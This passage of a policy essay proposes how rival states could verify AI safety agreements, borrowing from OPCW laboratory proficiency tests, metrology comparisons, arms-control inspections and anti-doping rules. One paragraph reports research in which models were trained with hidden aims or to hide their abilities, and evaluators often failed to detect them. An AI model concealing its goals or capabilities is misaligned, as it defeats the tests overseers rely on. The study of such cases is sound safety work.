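Reporting a chemical that isn't there is a worse mistake than missing one, because in real casework a false positive could lead one government to accuse another of a war crime. Under a rule the OPCW adopted in 1997, a laboratory fails if it reports even one false positive. Three regular participants failed the fiftieth test this way (OPCW, 2022).

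To become designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and either three As or two As and a B on three tests in a row. It must then take a test at least once a year. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 states as of March 2026. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. Many of the 29 are military. One of the Russian laboratories belongs to the institute where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents.

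These laboratories' findings carry weight, even though none of the laboratories is neutral, because every government's laboratory takes the same test and may be graded by a laboratory from another country. All the Chinese, Russian, Iranian, British and American laboratories that took part in the fifty-eighth test earned an A. A government whose own laboratory is on the list cannot easily dismiss the others as incompetent. It can still object to how others collected the sample, as Russia did over Syria, or claim that the Director-General chose the laboratories unfairly.

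### What happens to a laboratory that fails

The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that does badly on a test, leaving its designated status in place, or withdraw that status. Either way, the laboratory stops receiving real samples but may do other work for the OPCW. Any laboratory that made an error must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take the next test.

Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The OPCW does not say which ones, but judging by the published grades, there appears to be one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists only one of 30 as suspended in August 2024. Two well-known laboratories, America's Lawrence Livermore and Britain's Porton Down, each got a B in the second test of 2023, but this did not affect their status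 because their other grades were As.

The Polish laboratory shows how the system treats a weaker member. It failed the fiftieth test, then earned an A, a B and an A, and was on the list by August 2024. In 2025 it got a C. It identified all seven chemicals in the next test, but as a trial participant, so the OPCW didn't grade its answers. The rule doesn't allow a C among the last three grades, so the laboratory needs three more good ones, which takes about eighteen months at two tests a year.

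The tests have not always resembled real cases. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, the organisers used to tell laboratories which container held the sample and which held the blank, whereas real samples arrive as three containers with no such labels. The report on the 2003 rehearsal had recommended unmarked vials. Conference slides by Atas from 2026 show that each set now contains a sample, a blank and a control, as in a real case.

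### How national measurement institutes compare results

Laboratories that measure an amount, as AI testers do, also have to agree on how close two results must be. Every large country has a metrology institute, which maintains its standards for mass, time and other quantities. In 1999 the institutes signed a mutual recognition arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name). Under it, several institutes measure the same object, or samples from the same batch, and each reports a value and a margin of uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers then calculate a reference value and publish how far each result is from it. If a result is further off than its stated margin allows, the institute has either made a mistake or claimed too much precision.

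America's NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology both take part in these comparisons. After the redefinition of the kilogram in 2019, they and several other institutes compared their methods of realising the new unit. The results varied too much for any one institute's result to serve as the standard, so the institutes agreed on a common value to use until the methods improve. Both countries therefore already have scientists used to settling measurement disagreements without accusing anyone.

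### Two institutes, one set of sealed probes

For an AI test, the two states could start with a list of institutes that have passed an examination like the OPCW's. Each state strikes out a few names, and they use the joint random number described earlier to choose two of the rest. It makes more sense for third-state institutes to run the test while both rivals watch. If one American and one Chinese institute ran it and both had to agree on a violation, the tested state's institute could block every bad result.

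The custodian gives each institute the same sealed probes and three unnamed models: the tested model and two *control models*, whose correct results the custodian knows in advance. One control is clean, and the custodian's engineers have trained a fault into the other, such as helping with attacks on power grids. If an institute reports a violation by the clean model or passes the faulty one, the custodian discards that institute's result on the tested model.

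A model is harder to disguise than a vial of liquid. Many models will output their maker's name if asked, and an engineer who can see the files can recognise a model by its size and structure. The custodian should load the models itself, send them only the agreed probes, and give the graders the answers in shuffled order without the models' names. An experienced grader may still recognise a company's style. Making both controls from the tested model would hide them better, but that model is itself under suspicion, so nobody could be sure that the clean control was clean. An older model from the same company, which many testers have already measured, would be a reasonable compromise.

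The controls also need to be obvious cases. Suppose an institute wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time and catches a real one 80% of the time. If the controls were as hard to judge as the tested model, the institute would get both right only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time, and the custodian would needlessly discard about a quarter of its results. Under the 25% limit used earlier, the clean control might assist with 10% of the dangerous requests and the faulty one with 45%. A competent institute with 200 probes would almost never misjudge either, so a mistake would suggest a problem with the institute.

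Before the test, the two states have to agree on the instructions the model receives, its software tools, the setting that makes its answers more or less random, and its *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write (a token is a word or part of one). Small changes of this kind altered some results in the Network's exercises, and the number of attempts matters as much. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer on 3% of attempts at each probe. With one attempt per probe its rate is 3%. If an institute allows ten attempts and counts the probe as failed when any of them is dangerous, the rate becomes

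1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%,

and the same model breaks the limit. This is the AI version of the laboratory that concentrated its sample in 2003. Ten attempts may well be the better test, since an attacker can also try ten times, but both institutes have to use the same number.

The tested state should be able to observe at least as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to observe. Its observers could watch the institute check the fingerprints of the model, the probes and the program, and confirm that nobody changes the settings or restarts the run. If the model is frozen and the panel will retire the probes, the observers could read everything. Otherwise they should see the machine but not the prompts. The developer keeps an identical copy of the model, much as an inspected state keeps its portion of a sample, and can rerun any probe that the key holders later open.

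Protecting the company's secrets limits what testers can learn in both fields. Some chemical companies insist that inspectors run their instruments in a restricted mode, which, according to the OPCW, may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in the sample. An enclave that releases only a score would likewise prevent the institutes from noticing that a model had failed for an unexpected reason.

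### When two laboratories are better than one

If each institute again has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real violation, and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly report a violation is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The chance that both catch a real one is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Requiring agreement therefore makes a false accusation twenty times less likely than relying on one institute, but it raises the share of violations missed from 20% to 36%. The last column of the table assumes that one tested model in ten is in violation.

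| Rule for declaring a violation | Wrongly accuses a compliant model | Catches a real violation | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | 5% | 80% | 36% |
| Either of two institutes | 9.75% | 96% | 48% |
| Both of two institutes | 0.25% | 64% | 3% |
| At least two of three institutes | 0.7% | 90% | 7% |

A single institute's report would be a poor basis for sanctions, since more than a third of its accusations would be false. Accepting the majority result of three institutes improves on a single institute in every column. The third is needed only when the first two disagree, which would happen for 32% of the violators and 9.5% of the compliant models, or about 12% of all tests. The random draw should choose all three at the start, because the tested state will veto the third institute if it can do so after learning of the split.

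These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent, and one faulty probe can break that assumption. Suppose each institute has a 5% false alarm rate, and 2 of those percentage points come from wrong answer keys in the shared probes. Both institutes will make those errors together. The chance that both wrongly report a violation is then about 2.1%, eight times the earlier figure, and adding more institutes can't bring it below 2%. The clean control gives some protection, because a key that counts harmless replies as assistance will often do the same to the clean model's replies. If the clean model fails a probe at both institutes, the custodian should have someone examine the probe before anyone announces a result.

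The OPCW has the same weakness, because its laboratories analyse portions of one sample. If someone contaminated the soil before the inspectors divided it, the laboratories will all agree on the wrong answer.

Two institutes can also share errors that come from the choice of probes. Suppose that each test uses 200 probes, the model may assist with at most 25% of requests, and an institute declares a violation when the model assists with 61 or more. By chance, an institute will declare a violation about 5% of the time for a model exactly at the limit, and about 80% of the time for a model that assists with 33% of requests. These are the error rates used above, and they arise even if the institute makes no mistakes. If both institutes run the same 200 probes, an unlucky draw affects them both, so their agreement adds much less evidence than the table suggests.

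Giving each institute its own 200 probes would restore most of the independence, but it would use 400 of a bank of 600, and if the scores differed, nobody could tell whether the probes or the institutes were responsible. A good compromise is 100 shared probes and 100 separate ones for each institute. The custodian can use the shared probes to look for laboratory errors, since both institutes should get nearly the same results on them. The separate probes make it less likely that the same unlucky draw affects both scores.

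The two states could also add their institutes' results together instead of requiring both institutes to reach the same verdict. Suppose each institute runs 200 separate probes and the agreement sets the threshold at 125 failures out of 400. A model at the limit would reach that threshold about 0.3% of the time, almost the same as when both must agree, but a model that fails 33% of probes would reach it 79% of the time instead of 64%. Requiring both to agree wastes information by treating an institute that counted 60 failures as if it had found nothing.

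However, adding the results gives a dishonest institute more influence, since it could push the total over the threshold alone by reporting extra failures. A limit on how far the two scores may differ would reduce this risk. If a model fails about 25% of probes, two honest institutes running 200 separate probes each will get scores more than about 9 percentage points apart only one time in twenty. If the gap is wider than that, the custodian should withhold the verdict and find out why.

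### What AI testers still lack

A chemist makes a control by weighing a known amount of a substance into a vial, but testers can't measure an AI model's willingness to help an attacker so directly. Even if an engineer trains a fault into a model, its failure rate depends on the probes and on what the graders count as assistance, which the rival states disagree about. Several institutes would have to test each control model and agree on its failure rate and margin of error, as metrology institutes do for a reference material. No organization is known to certify control models for governments in this way.

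Researchers have shown that planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it is practical. In 2025 Anthropic trained a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Later that year Britain's AISI ran a similar contest with models that one team had trained to hide their abilities, and the other team couldn't reliably tell these from the normal ones. Models like these would be useless as controls for checking an institute's competence, because even a good institute would fail to identify them. Controls for routine use should have crude faults, and testers should keep studying subtle ones separately.

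Control models also become less useful over time. An institute that has tested one may recognise it next time, and a government that obtains a copy can teach its own institute what to look for. The custodian would need a supply of new ones, each certified.

The 9-point tolerance calculated above allows only for chance. Nobody knows how much two competent institutes would differ for other reasons, such as the software that runs the model or the graders' habits, especially on long tasks where the model uses tools. Five institutes, including an American and a Chinese one, could find out without a treaty by running the same 100 public tasks on the same open-weight model, reporting their scores before seeing anyone else's, and publishing the differences. After a few rounds they would know what gap to expect between honest laboratories. The results would also provide a first set of grades for the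 institutes by showing whose scores were consistently far from the rest.

Finding enough institutes may be the hardest part. The fifty-eighth OPCW test drew 32 laboratories from 25 states. An AI test organized the same way would need one institute to prepare the control models, another to evaluate the answers, and at least three more to take part. If the rivals insisted, all of these would have to be outside their two states. The Network has only nine members besides the United States, and few have done this work on their own. The OPCW says it runs a preparatory test for beginners and pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones for training. The two rivals could pay for something similar.

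Even if two institutes ran the test without error, their results could not show that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. Confirming that requires the separate fingerprint check described earlier.

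## Deciding disputes over unfair probes

In the earlier example, an agreement lets a model fail at most 5% of the probes for some very dangerous class of request. In a test of 200 probes, a Chinese model gives a dangerous reply to 14, or 7%, and the Chinese government objects that six of the 14 are unfair. If an objection succeeds, the custodian strikes the probe from both the failures and the total.

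| Objections upheld | Failures | Probes left | Failure rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 200 | 7.0% | No |
| Three | 11 | 197 | 5.6% | No |
| Four | 10 | 196 | 5.1% | No |
| Five | 9 | 195 | 4.6% | Yes |
| Six | 8 | 194 | 4.1% | Yes |

China needs to win five of its six objections to overturn the result, and since it could, someone has to hear them. If the model had failed 40 probes, winning all six objections would still leave 34 failures in 194 probes, or 17.5%, and opening the disputed probes would use them up without changing the result. The office should therefore hear a dispute only when the objections together could overturn the result.

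Arms control treaties and anti-doping rules cover most of the steps in such a dispute, and a procedure for probes can borrow from them.

### Objecting to the test as a whole

A government that thinks a test is a pretext should have to object before the test starts, while it doesn't know the result. Two arms control treaties let a council vote on that kind of objection, but one lets the inspection go ahead unless the council blocks it, while the other requires the council's approval first.

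Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to any site on another member's territory. The visit goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council cancels it within 12 hours "by a three-quarter majority of all its members", which is 31 of 41. The Council may cancel only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

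The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires a vote in favour. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an on-site inspection needs "at least 30 affirmative votes" from a 51-member council within 96 hours. The accuser and the accused may join the debate but may not vote. No council has ever held such a vote, because the treaty is not in force. According to the text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, 44 listed states must ratify it first, including the United States and China, which have not.

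The difference would matter a good deal to a small probe office. Suppose its board has eleven seats, one for each rival and nine for third states. Under the chemical rule, cancelling a test would take nine votes, so all nine third states would have to agree. Under the Test-Ban Treaty's proportion, approving a test would take seven votes, so a rival could block it by persuading three third states to abstain. The chemical rule protects better against such pressure. But the board could hardly ever stop a test that was a pretext, so the tested state would have to rely on other protections, such as observers and a sealed machine that releases only the score.

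The 12-hour deadline makes sense for chemicals, which a government can move overnight. For a model, the office could require the developer to deposit a sealed copy on the day of the request and then give the board ten days to decide.

Nobody has used the chemical rule either. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions in countries including Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Russia could not have vetoed the request, so the voting rule does not explain why they never made it.

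Governments probably have other reasons for not requesting inspections. An inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused, who could then demand one in return. A request must also state the grounds for suspicion, which may expose the accuser's sources. The probe office could avoid many of these problems by testing both states' models on a fixed schedule, so that asking for a test does not amount to an accusation.

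### Settling it in private

Governments do use the milder parts of the chemical rules. A state can have the Council ask another state to explain a suspicious situation, and the reply is due within 10 days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used this procedure with Russia on 5 March 2026. Britain's ambassador, Rampling, linked the request to the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and demanded a full answer in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

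Russia replied on 13 March, within the limit, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). A deadline can evidently produce a reply, but it can't ensure that the reply is a good one. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote to the organisation again on 4 May. That was exactly 60 days after the request, when the convention lets an unsatisfied state call for a special session of all the members without claiming urgency.

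The United States and the Soviet Union handled disputes more discreetly. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints about the two 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each government sent a commissioner and a deputy to Geneva at least twice a year, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

This worked for misunderstandings. The Soviets complained that the shelters placed over American missile silos during construction hid the silos from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. The Americans asked about new Soviet silos that looked like extra missile launchers, and the Soviets said they were command posts, which later intelligence supported. But the commission failed to resolve a real violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty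 on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the breach until 1989.

The commission's method would suit the first ten days of a probe dispute. The office would give the provisional result to the two governments only, and their engineers would go through the failures together. An American official can admit to a missing file much more easily before Washington has announced that a Chinese model is dangerous. But the commission could decide only when both sides agreed, so a state with a failing model could block a decision by continuing to disagree. After ten days, the dispute should go to someone who can rule on it.

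### Who rules on it

The IAEA's agreements with the states it inspects provide for arbitration. Under its agreement with East Germany, printed in that country's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972), each side names one arbitrator and those two elect a third. Any two of the three can decide. Since each side's arbitrator will usually support that side, the third normally settles the case.

The same clause excludes the most important disputes. It covers any disagreement over the agreement "except a dispute with regard to a finding by the Board under Article 19". Under that article, the Board of Governors can find that the agency is unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The arbitrators may therefore interpret the agreement but cannot overturn such a finding. Iran's agreement contains the same exception.

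If the probe office copied this rule, China could ask arbitrators to define "assist" but not to strike six probes once the office's board had declared a violation. The office should instead have the arbitrators rule on the probes first. The custodian would then recalculate the score, and the board would decide only the consequences of that score.

Some older IAEA agreements cover a single reactor or shipment and have three parties, typically a supplier, a buyer and the agency. Fisher (2023) explains that each party names an arbitrator, but if all three agree that a dispute concerns only two of them, the third does not have to. This rule would suit a complaint that an institute had used the wrong settings, because that concerns only the tested state and the office. But the testing state would have to agree to stay out, and it would rarely want to when its accusation depended on the outcome.

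The IAEA's agreements allow 30 days for naming the first two arbitrators and another 30 for electing the third. A company may replace its model within those two months, so the probe office should appoint its arbitrators before the first test. Each rival could name one, and the two could agree on several possible chairs, one of whom would be drawn at random for each case. Hostile states have accepted such a tribunal before. Since 1981, three Iranians, three Americans and three judges from other countries have sat on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which has closed more than 3,900 cases. It continued its work after two of the Iranian judges assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984. Its cases were mostly about money, though, and Iran had set aside funds to pay American claimants.

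### What a state may object to

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect in January, allows an athlete who fails a test to challenge the laboratory's work and its scientific methods. The athlete cannot argue that a substance should never have been on the banned list, because the agency's choice of what to ban is "final and shall not be subject to any challenge by an Athlete".

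For probes, the equivalent of the banned list is the specification that both rivals approved before anyone wrote a question. A state should not be able to reopen the choice of subjects, the definition of assistance or the 5% limit after its model has failed. It should be able to object that a probe is broken or departs from the specification, or that an institute ran it wrongly. The Test-Ban Treaty requires a request for an inspection to rest on technical evidence, and a state that objects to a probe should likewise identify the fault and explain how it could have caused the failure.

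China's six objections might look like this after an independent specialist has examined the probes:

| Objection | Type | Specialist's view |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key marks a safety warning as dangerous help | Broken probe | Correct |
| The grading program records a crash as a successful break-in | Broken probe | Correct |
| The task asks about a subject outside the specification | Outside the specification | Correct |
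| The institute allowed ten attempts instead of one | Wrong procedure | Correct; the model refused at the first attempt |
| The Chinese translation makes the request sound like a school exercise | Broken probe | Uncertain |
| The probe is about power grids, where Chinese models do badly | Unfair subject | Wrong; the specification includes power grids |

Statistics showing an author effect could help the specialist decide where to look, but they would not settle any of these objections, because they describe a set of probes, not a fault in a particular one.

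The Test-Ban Treaty would give an inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft report. Its deadlines are short because the evidence fades. The radioactive gas xenon-133, one sign of an underground explosion, loses half its radioactivity in about five days. A sealed copy of the model does not fade, so a dispute over a probe can take longer, and a specialist may need several days to rerun a long hacking task. If private talks fail, ten more days for objections and ten for a ruling would bring the whole process to a month.

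Somebody also has to decide what happens to the model during that month. Anti-doping authorities can suspend an athlete provisionally before the hearing. An unreleased model should stay unreleased, so that its developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already use is a much more serious step and would be hard to justify on a provisional 7%.

### Letting the objector see the probe

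The Chinese government can't show that a probe is faulty without reading it, and once its experts have read it, the probe is no longer secret. The simplest answer is for the custodian to show the experts all 14 failed probes with the model's replies and then retire all 14, whether or not China objected to them. At three person-days per probe, replacing them takes 42 person-days, or less than two days for a panel of 24. In a bank of 600, the other 586 stay sealed.

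Those numbers somewhat understate the loss, because the probes that a dangerous model fails are the most useful in the bank. An author who built a task around an obscure software flaw may not know of another. Any retest also needs fresh probes.

A probe can be retired without being published. It may contain hazardous chemistry, and the tested state will want to keep the model's replies from its rival. The IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns from inspections, except that it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for their work, "only to the extent necessary" for the agency to do its job.

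The probe office could apply the same rule. The arbitrators, the specialist and two experts from the tested state would read the material in the custodian's building, without telephones. The Test-Ban Treaty also lets an inspected state mark information in the draft report that it thinks should not circulate. The tested state could do the same with the model's replies before the office sent its report to the rival.

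If the rival wanted an observer at the hearing, the office could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the inspected state refuse the accuser's observer but requires the final report to record the refusal.

Disputes are harder to decide when the testing state refuses to let its rival see a probe at all. This is most likely with the few probes that each rival may add without the other's review. The office could have a neutral specialist read such a probe and rule on it alone. British courts have tried something similar in security cases since the late 1990s. A *special advocate* sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was not enough when the accused knew only general allegations, because they could not tell the advocate how to reply. A developer that knew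 only "probe 412, cyber" would be in the same position.

The office should therefore let the testing state choose between disclosing a disputed probe and having it removed from the score. The office could still report withheld probes separately, but any finding of a violation would have to hold without them.

### Who has to prove what

In the example, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The specialist agrees with four of China's objections, rejects one and is unsure about the translation. If China has to prove that the translation is faulty, the probe stays and the model is in violation at 10 of 196. If the office has to prove that the probe is sound, the probe is dropped and the model passes at 9 of 195.

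Anti-doping rules divide this burden. The organisation that accuses an athlete must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, a standard higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel presumes, however, that the laboratory followed WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025). To rebut that, the athlete must show that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The accuser must then prove that the departure did not cause it. A breach that could not have affected the result does not help the athlete, even if the athlete calls it "fundamental".

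Under this approach, China would first have to find a departure from the panel's procedure in the translation, such as records showing that nobody had checked the Chinese against the original. A bad translation could plausibly make a model mistake an attack for homework, so the burden of proof would then pass to the office. The office could have a translator correct the wording and have the specialist run the corrected probe on the sealed copy several times. If the model still helped, the failure would stand. A probe office is better placed to carry this burden than an anti-doping agency, which can't rerun the events that led to an athlete's test result.

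WADA also presumes that approved scientific methods are valid, and an athlete who disputes a method must notify the agency first. When such a dispute reaches the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the agency can have the judges appoint a scientific expert. A reviewed probe deserves a weaker presumption than WADA's methods get. If only 3% of 200 probes wrongly scored a harmless reply as dangerous, a harmless model would fail about six of them for that reason alone. If a model failed 14 probes, it would then not be unusual for six of those failures to be false. The office should have a person read every failure before it announces even a provisional result, and the presumption should apply only to probes that passed both the panel's review and this check.

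The Code also lets a hearing panel draw an adverse inference when an accused athlete refuses to appear and answer questions. The arbitrators should be able to draw one against either side, such as a developer that would not explain an odd reply or a testing state whose test writers would not explain an answer key.

### Why a second sample works differently for a model

An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. If bottle A tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyse bottle B. The accuser can then rely on the two bottles as sufficient proof only if bottle B confirms the result. The athlete must receive notice of the opening of bottle B, and an independent witness can help to show that the laboratory opened it properly.

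The closest equivalent for AI is to rerun the 14 failed probes on the sealed copy. This would reveal a mistake by the institute, such as wrong settings, but not a wrong answer key.

Copying the rule that B must confirm A would also favour the model, because many models can answer the same probe differently from one run to the next. Suppose 28 of the 200 probes draw a dangerous reply half the time, and the rest never do. The first run will produce about 14 failures, and rerunning those 14 will confirm about seven. The measured rate would fall from 7% to 3.5%, although neither the model nor the probes had changed. The institutes should instead rerun all 200 and average the two results, which would still be near 7%.

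### Striking, re-marking and retesting

The custodian should strike a probe when the task itself is broken or off the subject, because the model's reply is then not useful evidence. When the probe is sound and only the marking was wrong, the reply is still good evidence, and the custodian should re-mark it as a pass. The choice can change the verdict. If the custodian strikes all four of the successfully challenged probes, the model has failed 10 of 196, or 5.1%. If all four had needed only re-marking, it would have failed 10 of 200, which is exactly 5% and within the limit. In the example, two need striking and two need re-marking, so the model has failed 10 of 198, or about 5.05%, which is still a violation. The two states therefore have to define these categories before any test.

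A tested state will not report broken probes that its model passed, such as hacking tasks that no model could complete. At the 16% fault rate used earlier, around 30 of the 186 passes would be broken. Suppose the arbitrators strike five failures, leaving the model with 9 failures in 195 probes, or 4.62%. If the testing state then had 16 broken passes struck, the model would have 9 failures in 179 probes, or 5.03%, and would be in violation again. Both sides should therefore be able to object, under the same deadline, and the specialist should check a random sample of the passes as well as all the failures. The custodian should publish a new score only after every ruling is in, so that the two governments don't announce opposite verdicts in the meantime.

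A retest with fresh probes is better than rescoring when the arbitrators have struck many of the original ones. The agreement might require a retest if they strike more than a tenth of the test, since a bank with that many faulty probes in one draw probably has more in the rest.

### Should 5.1% count as a violation?

The model failed 10 of 196 probes. One fewer failure would have cleared it, and chance could easily account for that difference. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, which the agreement allows, would fail at least 10 of 196 probes about 52% of the time. It would fail at least 14 of 200, the original result, about 13% of the time, so that result was weak evidence too.

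The testing state will reply that limits must be enforced exactly, because developers will treat any tolerance as the new limit. Anti-doping rules are that strict for most substances, for which "any reported quantity" is a violation. For a few that athletes may take in moderation, WADA sets a threshold and a higher *decision limit*, which allows for measurement error, and a laboratory reports a violation only above the decision limit. The threshold for the asthma drug salbutamol is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and the decision limit is 1,200.

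States could treat complete instructions for a nerve agent like a drug with no threshold, so that one failure would count as a violation once chemists from both sides had confirmed it. For a 5% limit on 200 probes, a sensible decision limit is 16 failures, which a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would reach about 4% of the time. Under that rule, 14 failures would not have been a violation, and nobody would have had to open the six disputed probes.

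The testing state bears the risk of this tolerance, because a model with a true failure rate of 7% would reach 16 failures only about a third of the time. If the testing state cannot accept a 7% rate, it would do better to negotiate a lower limit from the start. With a limit of 3% and a trigger of 11 failures, a model exactly at the limit would reach the trigger only about 4% of the time, while a model at 7% would reach it more than 80% of the time.

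Results above the limit but below the trigger should lead to something milder than sanctions, such as a private warning and a second test with new probes. A second test of 200 probes will not always settle the matter, because telling a 7% model from a 5% one with the usual error rates takes about 820 probes, more than the whole bank. Even so, a milder response gives both governments less reason to fight over the translation of a single question.

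### Making abuse expensive

Both arms control treaties provide for penalties against states that misuse inspection requests. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to ask for one and, if so, whether it "should bear any of the financial implications". For "frivolous or abusive" requests, the Test-Ban Treaty's council could charge the accuser for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection and the Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, so there is no evidence that these penalties deter misuse.

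The cost of a probe dispute would not deter a large state, because replacing six probes takes 18 working days, which either rival could easily pay for. Losing the right to demand tests for a year would be a real loss for a state that abuses testing, for example by passing the transcripts to its intelligence service. The board's third states have to impose this penalty, because the tested state would gain from proving abuse and would allege it often.

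Even a state that has made many bad objections should not lose the right to object, because that would give it a good excuse to reject the next result. A better penalty is to bar its own experts from reading failed probes for a time and have a neutral specialist read them and raise objections on its behalf. The state could then still challenge unfair probes, but it could not use objections to study the test bank.

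The board should judge abuse by a pattern of lost objections, not a single loss, because even carefully reviewed tests contain many faults. A state that disputed probes at random from a bank in which 16% were faulty would have only about a 0.5% chance of losing 30 objections in a row. A run like that would suggest that the state was objecting to delay results or to read more probes, but it could also mean that the probes were unusually good or that the arbitrators were biased. Before imposing a penalty, the board should have a specialist from outside the office re-examine a few of the rejected objections.
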